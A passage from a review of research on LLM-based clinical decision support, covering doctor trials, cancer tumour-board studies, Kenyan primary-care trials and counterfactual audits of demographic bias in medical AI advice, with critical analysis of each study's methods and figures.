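Their own experiment used one filmed case of chest pain. Fifty US doctors, recruited through Stanford University, watched an actor play a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman perform the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions, saw advice from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then change their answers.

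| Patient in the film | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Most of the improvement came from the question that doctors had found hardest. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% chose it at first. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

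The trial randomised only which film each doctor watched. Every doctor received the AI's help, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering the case. GPT-4 also worked from a written summary that named a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, while the doctors had to spot it in an image. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

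The equal gains suggest that the advice did not widen the difference between the two patients. But the initial scores favoured the Black woman, the reverse of what an earlier study with the same films had found, so this one case is weak evidence about bias in general. All the doctors saw the same prepared advice for the first two questions, so the trial, unlike a counterfactual audit, could not detect a model that treats patients differently by race.

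When the team gave ChatGPT the case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which the trial had marked as wrong. A doctor who relied on ChatGPT might have started getting worse advice without warning.

*AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a small clinic. In this study, 102 Indonesian doctors estimated the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke for nine invented patients and chose preventive treatment. Each doctor had no help with three patients, a standard risk calculator for three, and a tool that represented AI for three. The doctors did not know which of the two tools was meant to be the AI.

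| Correct decisions | No help | Standard calculator | "AI" tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | 44.1% | 45.8% | 70.9% |
| Statin, to lower cholesterol | 35.3% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| Aspirin | 67.3% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 80.1% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Referral for further tests | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.2% |

A general practitioner, not an AI, wrote the tool's advice. Three heart specialists checked it, and the same four people set the correct answers. The 27-point gain in judging risk is therefore close to a best case, because the advice was almost always right. Even with it, the doctors misjudged 29% of the patients. The tool didn't explain its advice, and some doctors wanted to know which risk factors had led to it. Language may have been another obstacle, since the advice was in English and a fifth of the doctors described their English reading as basic.

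For statins, the standard calculator, an existing tool that uses no AI, produced 25 of the 29 points of improvement. The "AI" advice did not cover referral, which meant sending a patient to a facility one to three hours away. Correct referrals fell when doctors used the advice, though the drop was not statistically significant. In cancer care, a tool that names the right drug but doesn't suggest referral to a liver surgeon could have a similar weakness.

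The doctors were also less isolated than the title suggests. Of the 102, 63 were training as heart specialists, and only 11 worked in community health centres.

Doctors in Pakistan gained about as much from a real LLM. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial, run from December 2024 to May 2025, of doctors who had all taken a course on using LLMs. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, reports that 58 doctors took part. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnosis, compared with 43% for those with ordinary online resources.

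This 28-point gain is much larger than the two-point gain in the US trial. One reason may be that the Pakistani doctors without AI scored far lower than their US counterparts, which left more room for improvement, although the cases may not have been equally hard. The 20-hour course may also have taught the doctors to get more from the tool. LUMS concludes that such training is essential, but the trial can't show this because both groups took the course.

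GPT-4o alone again scored higher than the doctors who used it. In 31% of cases, however, the doctors did better, mostly because GPT-4o had missed warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances.

### When the advice is wrong

A second Pakistani trial tested that protection by deliberately giving some doctors bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers critically.

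Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm from each error. Only half the cases contained an error, so if the doctors did equally well on the rest, they lost about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the mistakes.

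Current models make serious errors in far fewer than half of ordinary cases, so the trial exaggerates how often doctors would be misled. It may also underestimate how likely they would be to believe each mistake, because a doctor who has seen a tool succeed a hundred times has more reason to trust it than one who has seen it make three errors in an afternoon. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have done with no advice.

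The timing of the advice may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors were more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Doctors in the chest-pain trial had to answer first, which may have kept them more critical. A hospital could adopt the same rule, but it would help little when the doctor had no idea how to treat the patient, as was probably common at the Mongolian hospital that followed Watson's advice.

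### Whether weaker doctors gain most

Less specialised doctors make more mistakes, so they have more to gain from good advice. Experts may also ignore it more often. Medical Economics reports that people distrust algorithms in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, and that the distrust is strongest among highly trained experts.

Results from stroke treatment fit this argument well. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, non-specialists chose the right treatment 60.0% of the time alone and 84.6% with an LLM. Junior specialists improved from 66.7% to 83.3%, so the two groups did about equally well with an LLM. Expert specialists also improved, but not significantly. The comparison of oncologists using Watson showed a similar pattern, though the doctors were scored against Watson's own ratings.

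Studies of cancer images are less tidy. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* gives the following results for radiologists in Singapore:

| Radiologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 75.8% | 78.9% | 3.1 |
| Senior residents | 76.1% | 80.4% | 4.3 |
| Consultants | 82.3% | 83.9% | 1.6 |

The consultants gained least, but the largest gain was not in the most junior group. In *OTC-NET*, a study of ovarian masses, a junior and a senior radiologist improved by similar amounts, while one of intermediate experience did not improve. The study had only one radiologist at each level, so the differences may reflect the individuals more than their experience. *Deep learning ensemble models for CT-based differentiation* found larger gains among junior radiologists assessing bone tumours. Both studies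 tested image reading, which is a different task from choosing a treatment.

However, someone who doesn't know the right answer is less able to recognise a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the clearest test of this, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

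| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones when the suggestion was right, but were correct less than half as often as the very experienced group when it was wrong. Experience gave only partial protection, because even the very experienced radiologists got most cases with a wrong suggestion wrong.

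These figures make it possible to estimate how reliable a tool has to be before it narrows the gap. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, the gap in accuracy between very experienced and inexperienced radiologists is:

gap = 2.6*p* + 25.7(1 − *p*) = 25.7 − 23.1*p*

| Suggestions that are right | Inexperienced | Very experienced | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 2.6 |
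| 90% | 73.7% | 78.6% | 4.9 |
| 70% | 61.7% | 71.3% | 9.5 |

Dratsch's experiment did not measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions. In the Singapore study, consultants were 6.5 points more accurate than junior residents when neither used AI. If the unaided gap in Dratsch's experiment were the same, suggestions would have to be right at least 83% of the time to narrow it. That figure is only a rough guide because the two studies used different scans and measures, and the threshold for cancer treatment could be quite different.

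Less experienced doctors come close to the experts when the advice is good, but fall further behind them when it is bad. In oncology, LLMs should therefore narrow the decision gap for common cases that a guideline settles, but they could widen it for recurrent and borderline cancers, where their advice is less dependable.

### Losing skill and gaining it

Even good advice could weaken doctors' skills over time if they stop working through cases themselves. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented this among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they used AI to help with colonoscopies. Endoscopists practise the same task constantly, but a generalist who sees a particular lung cancer subtype once in several years has less skill in treating it to lose. The danger is that such a doctor never learns to treat it or to notice when the tool is wrong.

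General oncologists have more to lose if their own judgement declines. If AMIE's ratings are even roughly right, that judgement was better than the tool's, and its decline would leave a community practice less able to catch mistakes.

AI can also help train clinicians. In *AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency*, Ji, Xiao and Li (2026) randomly assigned 124 breast oncology residents in China to three months of ordinary training or an AI-based programme. The programme chose study material to fit each resident's weaknesses and offered about 25 virtual patients, with an AI mentor that pointed out errors. It also included about 20 simulated tumour board meetings, which used mixed-reality equipment to place virtual colleagues in a real room.

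The AI system did not recommend treatments for real patients, and the residents had to work out their own plans for the test cases. The trial therefore measured what the residents had learned, unlike the experiments with AI advice.

| Outcome | Ordinary training | AI-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targeted drugs | 82.2% | 90.1% |
| Choosing chemotherapy | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| Knowledge retained after six months | 74.2% | 86.7% |
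| Passed the specialty examination | 67.6% | 90.3% |
| Study time per week | 20.6 hours | 10.6 hours |

These are large gains for half the study time, but AI may not explain all of them. The programme combined AI with simulation, frequent feedback and a dashboard that instructors used to guide residents, and the trial did not test these parts separately. Residents and teachers also knew who was in which group. The published account is inconsistent about prior experience, since the rules excluded anyone who had used AI-assisted training before, yet 20 of the 124 residents had some experience of AI-based learning.

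Ji and colleagues also report fewer surgical complications and shorter hospital stays among patients of the AI-trained residents, but they call these results exploratory. The trial randomised residents, not patients, so differences between the patients could explain the results.

All three hospitals were large urban teaching hospitals, where senior doctors reviewed the cases and supervised the residents. A doctor working alone in a rural hospital would have no supervisors and probably no mixed-reality equipment. The virtual patients might be easier to use there because they need much less equipment, and 25 practice cases could be more cases of a rare cancer than that doctor would otherwise see in a career.

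## Studies with live patients in general, rural and low-income settings

Few researchers have tested AI treatment advice on live cancer patients, and only one sizeable study appears to have involved doctors at general and rural hospitals. Such studies matter because a tool that helps doctors in an experiment, where they get a tidy case and time to read it, may not help them in a clinic with incomplete records, a queue of patients and drugs that may be out of stock.

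### Four Ukrainian cancer hospitals

Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, built an AI system for planning cancer treatment and tried it in 728 cases. Four regional cancer hospitals took part, each with an experienced tumour board, along with 37 doctors from general and rural hospitals. The system works in three stages:

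1. LLMs turn the inputs into a machine-readable form. They extract individual recommendations from an NCCN guideline, convert the patient's record into a standard profile and identify what the doctor is asking.
2. An LLM receives the profile, the question and the recommendations that fit the patient. It drafts a preliminary decision with a preferred treatment, alternatives and options to avoid, and gives reasons for each.
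3. The same LLM checks the draft against the guideline and the profile, and scores their agreement from 0 to 100%. If the score is at least 80%, the doctor sees the recommendation. If it is lower, or if the check finds a serious safety problem, the system withholds the recommendation and asks the doctor to correct the case.

The final check can catch a draft that contradicts the guideline, but it is less useful against mistakes made in the first stage. If the system recorded the enlarged lymph nodes of the woman with lung cancer as free of cancer, the draft might recommend immediate surgery. That draft would probably pass the check, because the check relies on the same profile. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not report how often the check blocked a recommendation.

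Researchers compared four ways of reaching a diagnosis and treatment plan. In the group that used both a board and AI, the case went back to the board if the two disagreed. The table shows how often the diagnosis or plan later changed.

| Who decided | Patients at start | Changed by one month | Changed by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour board | 226 | 29 of 221 (13.1%) | 57 of 203 (28.1%) |
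| AI alone | 206 | 18 of 205 (8.8%) | 48 of 197 (24.3%) |
| Tumour board and AI | 147 | 7 of 144 (4.9%) | 19 of 129 (14.7%) |
| General or rural doctor with AI | 149 | Not reported | Not reported |

Plans changed about half as often when the board also had AI. The difference at six months was 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 22, from a simple calculation using the counts), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference between the board alone and AI alone was small enough to be due to chance.

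### Other explanations for the Ukrainian results

The groups may have differed from the start. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan write only that the cases "were divided into 4 groups". They mention no randomisation or other rule, and they do not compare the cancers and stages in each group. If harder cases tended to go to the board alone, its plans would have changed more often anyway. Hypothetically, if plans changed for 10% of straightforward patients and 40% of difficult ones, whoever made the decisions, the board's 28% would mean that 60% of its patients were difficult, compared with about a sixth in the combined group, where 15% of plans changed. That would be a large imbalance, but the published results do not rule it out.

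Cases in the combined group also got a second review whenever the board and the AI disagreed. A second group of doctors might have caught the same problems without any AI. To separate the effect of the AI from that of the second review, the researchers would have needed a group whose cases the board reviewed twice.

Some patients dropped out, including 18 of the 147 in the combined group and 23 of the 226 in the board group. Some left because they developed a condition that excluded them from the study, such as a relapse or another serious illness, and their plans were the most likely to change. In the most extreme case, where every missing patient in the combined group had a changed plan and no missing patient in the board group did, the rate of changed plans would be 25% in both groups.

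Even a real reduction in changed plans would be weak evidence of better decisions. Doctors change good plans when a tumour grows or a drug proves too toxic, as happened with some patients in Monza. They can also keep a bad plan because nobody notices the mistake, and they may be slower to question a plan that a board approved and a computer also recommended. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan did not study why plans changed or report survival or complications.

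Some of the published figures conflict. By six months, the diagnosis had changed for 16 patients in the combined group and the plan for 20, but the reported total is 19. That total should be at least 20 if it counts patients with either change, or at most 16 if it counts patients with both. The separate results do agree in direction, with plans changing for 25.1% of the board's patients and 15.5% of the combined group's.

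The times have a similar problem. Preparation and decision together should equal the total, but only the board's figures add up.

| Minutes per patient | Preparation | Decision | Published total | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour board | 21.3 | 15.6 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| AI alone | 19.7 | 2.1 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| Tumour board and AI | 26.9 | 4.9 | 29.2 | 31.8 |

Calculated from the sums, the board's time saving with AI was 14%, not the published 21%. Its discussion time also fell from about 16 minutes to five, perhaps because the easy cases were settled with AI or because specialists spent less time thinking about the hard ones.

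It is also unclear which AI the researchers tested. They name GPT-5.1 Thinking as the model that drafted and checked the plans, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) gives that model's release date as 12 November 2025. The researchers collected their data before then, between January 2023 and 1 October 2025. The patients' plans probably came from one or more earlier models, and the researchers may have described a later version of the system.

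The patients were also unusual. All were between 20 and 60 years old, with an average age of 37.6, even though the most common diagnosis was lung cancer, which mostly affects people over 60. The study excluded anyone who had a moderate or severe additional illness, earlier cancer treatment or a relapse. Older patients with several illnesses are common in rural hospitals, and guidelines alone are often not enough to decide their treatment.

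### The general and rural doctors

The 37 doctors outside the cancer hospitals were 15 surgeons, 11 gynaecologists and 11 family doctors. They had two hours of training and a month to practise, and then used the AI for 149 patients, an average of four each. These doctors matter most for the decision gap, but the study did not measure how good their decisions were. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan reported how often patients' plans changed in the other three groups, but not in this one.

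The researchers collected the doctors' decision times and opinions instead. Before the study, all 37 doctors took more than half an hour to decide on a plan, and eight took more than an hour. After six months, 23 of the remaining 34 took less than half an hour and none took more than an hour. Faster decisions help busy doctors, but some doctors may have decided faster because they accepted the advice without checking it.

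After six months, 33 of the 34 doctors rated the AI good or very good for treatment planning, and 31 would recommend it to colleagues, but only 22 wanted to keep using it. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan attribute this to conservatism and to the doctors' many patients without cancer. A doctor who sees a few cancer patients a year may also have little reason to keep using a separate tool, even if it is good.

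The results support the claim that doctors outside oncology could use the system and mostly liked it, but not the researchers' broader conclusion that AI "empowers" these doctors to produce evidence-based recommendations. The four tumour boards could have tested that conclusion by reviewing the 149 plans alongside plans that similar doctors had made without AI, without knowing who had made each plan.

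### Smaller studies in oncology

A very small German study shows more clearly what an AI added to a board's decisions. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two small LLMs on an ordinary laptop at the university hospital in Mainz, so that no patient data left the building. The board discussed 17 patients as usual and saw the AI's recommendations only after it had decided. The ethics committee allowed the board to change a decision only if the AI had raised something that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

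This happened in one of 17 cases (6%). The board added an examination to its plan after one of the models, Google's Gemma 3, flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. Buhr and colleagues estimate that a study would need 240 patients to detect an improvement reliably.

The models' treatment advice was much less useful. The preferred treatment matched the board's for six patients with Gemma and for seven with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model. Board members judged Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings and gpt-oss's in 17%. The models mistook a biopsy for an attempt to remove the tumour, and sometimes ignored radiotherapy a patient had already received. For five patients, gpt-oss would also recommend nothing else until they had a PET-CT scan, which would typically mean a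 trip of about 150 km for a rural patient in Alberta.

These were small models without access to the text of any guideline, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The results are relevant to hospitals that have poor internet connections or cannot send patient data to an outside company. Such a hospital could still use a small model to look for missing tests and forgotten findings, because a doctor can check those in the record without knowing how to treat the cancer.

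There is even less evidence for using AI-assisted boards with rural patients. The Greek pilot that Husain and colleagues' review lists as a rural study was mostly a simulation. In *Remote AI Supported E-Multidisciplinary Oncology Conference in Breast Cancer*, Mammas, Mamma and colleagues (2022) compared the care that 40 breast patients, 32 of them with cancer, had already received with what a virtual AI-supported board proposed. They report 94% accuracy for surgery and radiotherapy and 97% for chemotherapy and for hormone therapy.

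Those figures are hard to interpret because Mammas and colleagues barely describe the AI, and their results table lists 36 correct positive answers and eight correct negative ones, a total of 44 for 40 patients. They mention only one patient whom a remote board helped to treat, a woman on the island of Kalymnos with a rare breast tumour. She had more chemotherapy after the board met in June 2021, but they do not report her outcome.

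Husain and colleagues found only four studies that met their criteria among 330 records. One of these followed live cancer patients at a regional site of an academic US centre. A model identified 100 patients at high risk of needing urgent care, who then reported their symptoms every day. Of those who enrolled, 22% needed acute care, compared with 39% of those who did not. But only 29% of the patients invited enrolled, and they may have been healthier or more organised than the rest. The programme also needed three full-time staff for 100 patients, which few rural hospitals could spare.

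PrecisCa.AI, an online service that can reach doctors anywhere, uses LLMs to give second opinions on anonymised cancer cases, and a specialist can review the answer on request. In about six weeks from December 2025, 89 clinicians on several continents submitted 256 cases. Every case got an answer, in two and a half minutes on average. Users rated only 43 of the answers, and gave those 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. These results show that the service works technically and that some doctors want it, but not whether the advice was right or whether anyone followed it. Many users heard about the service at a conference or from a colleague, so they may not have been isolated generalists.

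A larger study in Hyderabad, India, also used current patients. A tumour board and ChatGPT assessed 106 cases separately and had moderate to high agreement, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*. Because the study measured agreement, it has the same limits as the comparisons with past cases.

### Primary care clinics in Kenya

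The best evidence on AI advice for front-line clinicians comes from outside oncology. Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record. When a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, an LLM reviews it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

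*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

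The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes instead of better care. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

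The tool needed changes and staff support to work well in the clinics. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in its first month, clinicians who saw its red alerts left nearly as many problems uncorrected as clinicians who did not see them. Penda then trained a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others and showed clinicians how often they ignored red alerts compared with their peers. After that, the tool reduced errors more. Penda also had to stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics could not do, and cut its response time to under three seconds.

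A randomised trial at Penda followed almost immediately (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

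| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

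Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they gave a higher rating to a diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% greater with AI. But the tool made no clear difference to how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. Running the LLM cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that clinics saved on antibiotics.

The effect on patients was weak partly because many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Clinicians also often ignored the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only about 20% and rejected 23%. Unlike the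 earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

The trial's timing may also have hidden some of the benefit. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group, which had no AI, had probably used the tool for weeks. In the earlier study, clinicians with AI learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them, and the share of their visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Those who were then placed in the control group could have kept these habits.

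### What carries over to cancer care

The lessons about getting clinicians to use a tool probably also apply to cancer care. Clinicians use advice more when it appears in the patient's record than when they have to ask for it. A small hospital may also need someone to coach its staff and adapt the tool to the drugs and tests it has. Penda had a digital record, regular audits and its own quality team. Many rural hospitals lack these, so they might use the same tool less well, although they may also have more mistakes for it to correct.

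The practice clinicians got with the AI tool at Penda is harder to get in cancer care. In the first Penda study, a typical clinician saw about 400 of the included patients in 11 weeks, enough to learn when the tool is reliable. The Ukrainian doctors averaged four cancer patients each. At that rate, a doctor might never see the tool make a serious mistake, or might see one and not recognise it.

The stakes also differ because few cancers get better without treatment. Correcting a decision could help a cancer patient far more than someone with a cold, but a wrong decision could also do more harm. The physicians in the Kenyan trial judged 4% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a similar rate would be more worrying for advice about chemotherapy or a major operation. Fourteen days would also be too short to judge a cancer plan, because a patient who should have had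 surgery may feel no different for months.

Primary care could affect cancer more directly through earlier diagnosis. Late diagnosis is probably one reason rural women die more often of breast cancer, and a tool like AI Consult might prompt a clinician to examine a breast lump or refer a patient with unexplained bleeding. Neither Kenyan study reported how many cancers clinicians found, and there were probably few to find in the trial because only 1.5% of its patients were over 55.

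### Registered trials

The trial that comes closest to testing AI decision support in community oncology is in China. Tundra Space's *The Impact of Multimodal Digital Fusion AI-Assisted Decision Support System-Based Comprehensive Management* describes a study of county-level cancer patients who also have other illnesses, the kind of patients the Ukrainian study excluded. Researchers at a hospital in Xinxiang plan to measure survival, complications and use of medical resources. But they will not randomise the patients, and the AI is one part of a wider programme of care, so its contribution may be hard to isolate.

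Other registered oncology trials are further from a rural clinic:

- In a lung cancer trial, researchers will count how often clinicians change their decision after seeing an AI's recommendation, according to TrialX's *Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of AI Localization Models*. Those clinicians already belong to a multidisciplinary team.
- A hospital in Guangzhou is randomising 40 junior cancer doctors to write tumour board reports with or without an LLM (FindATrial's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports*).
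- The Paris hospital group is comparing six LLMs with tumour boards on 100 invented cases, as Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* describes.

*AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned primary care trial in a mountainous county in Guizhou, China. Researchers will randomise villages and give some of their doctors an AI app with training and support. The trial is due to run until September 2028. None of these trials randomises generalists who treat live cancer patients to work with or without AI advice.

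Such a trial would not have to be very large if specialists judged the treatment plans. If generalists chose a sound plan for 70% of patients without AI and 80% with it, the trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 435 in each group if it adjusted for similarities among one clinician's patients by as much as the Kenyan trial did.

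Showing that patients live longer would be much harder. If a sound plan raised a patient's chance of surviving two years by 20 percentage points, ten more sound plans per 100 patients would raise two-year survival by only two points, for example from 60% to 62%. The trial would need about 14,000 patients in each group to detect that difference.

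## Tests for differences between patients, languages and places

A tool that gives good advice on average can still serve some patients worse than others. It might recommend less treatment for a patient described as poor, or answer a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Yoruba. It might work well in the large hospitals where its developers tested it but badly in a small one, where the patients differ and the records are less complete. Researchers have studied the effects of patients' social details far more than those of language or place.

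### How a counterfactual audit works

In a counterfactual audit, researchers change only the patient's social details in a case and check whether the AI's advice changes. Comparisons between real patients cannot isolate the effect of those details as well, because rich and poor patients often differ in their health too. An audit tests the AI's own advice, unlike the Stanford chest-pain trial, which tested doctors.

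Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes one of the largest audits, run by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in New York. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details but different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about how urgently to see the patient, which tests to run, how to treat the problem and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

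The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. This is the most worrying result for cancer patients, because treatment depends on the cancer's stage, and someone who never has the scan may never be staged correctly.

The models recommended more care for other groups. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even without a clinical reason. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other patients, and that the main patterns appeared in all nine models. Changing the prompt reduced the bias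 in 67% of cases with GPT-4o but did not solve the problem.

### Separating bias from random variation

An LLM can also change its answer when nothing about the patient has changed, as the Korean tumour board study found. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens by running an AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

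An audit that finds a different answer in 9% of cases after changing a patient's race might therefore have found only random variation. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a real bias can barely change this "flip rate". For a yes-or-no decision, the expected flip rate is:

flip rate = average rate of random change + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends liver surgery in 60% of runs when a patient has an urban address and in 50% when the same patient has a rural one. Two urban runs would disagree 48% of the time and two rural runs 50% of the time, an average of 49%. An urban run and a rural run would disagree 50% of the time (0.49 + 0.10²). With the rural address, the model would recommend surgery for ten fewer patients in every 100, but the flip rate would rise by only one percentage point.

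The direction of the changes is more informative. In 1,000 such cases, changing the address from urban to rural would remove surgery from the advice in about 300 and add it in about 200. Without bias, the two numbers would be about equal.

Random variation probably does not explain the results of the emergency audit. Omar's team compared overall rates across 1,000 cases, where random changes should mostly cancel out. The team also ran 100 cases five times on each of the nine models and found no significant difference between the runs.

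A model that rates the same record consistently can still change its rating when an irrelevant line of text is added. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 352 records from a children's emergency department. They added one social detail at a time and told the models to ignore such details when rating urgency. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave identical ratings when the same record was repeated, but a note that the patient spoke English changed 19% of its ratings, and a note that the patient needed an interpreter changed 26%.

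Comparing the interpreter note only with the original record would make all 26% look like language bias. The difference between the two notes is smaller in total, but the interpreter note more often made the rating more urgent, in 17% of cases compared with 5% for the English note.

Larger models did not reliably give steadier ratings. Across all the social details, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B changed 41% of its ratings, while a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained on triage cases changed only 5%. The Qwen model still responded to medical facts, and raised the urgency in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure. Audits need a check like this because a model that ignored all new information would otherwise appear perfectly fair.

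### Studies that found little or no bias

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found no clear bias by race or sex in pain treatment across 17 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test used six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by a clinician, 20 of them about cancer pain. Versions of each case presented the patient as a man or a woman of one of four races, which the prompt either stated or only suggested through a name.

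None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The differences in rated pain were all less than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, and the first part of the study could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points. The audit did not vary income, insurance or address.

The choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient's race did. Depending on the model and its settings, 6% to 93% of answers gave the same white man the higher opioid dose. The clinician who wrote the 50 cases considered the lower dose correct in all of them, so a model could treat every group equally and still recommend the wrong dose for most patients.

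Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that an earlier study found no race or sex differences in opioid advice from GPT-4 and Gemini. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* describes another audit, which did find differences between social groups. It tested ten LLMs on 1,000 pain cases, half of them labelled as cancer, with 34 versions of each case that varied the patient's social description. The oncologist Yan Leyfman reports in *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models* that the models often recommended more or stronger opioids for marginalised groups, while also rating those patients as high risk. The audit included labels such as "unhoused", which may affect a model more than a name does.

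Published research may make bias look more common than it is. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* and reported bias in 22, but their table lists four that found little or none. They also warn that journals publish fewer studies with negative results.

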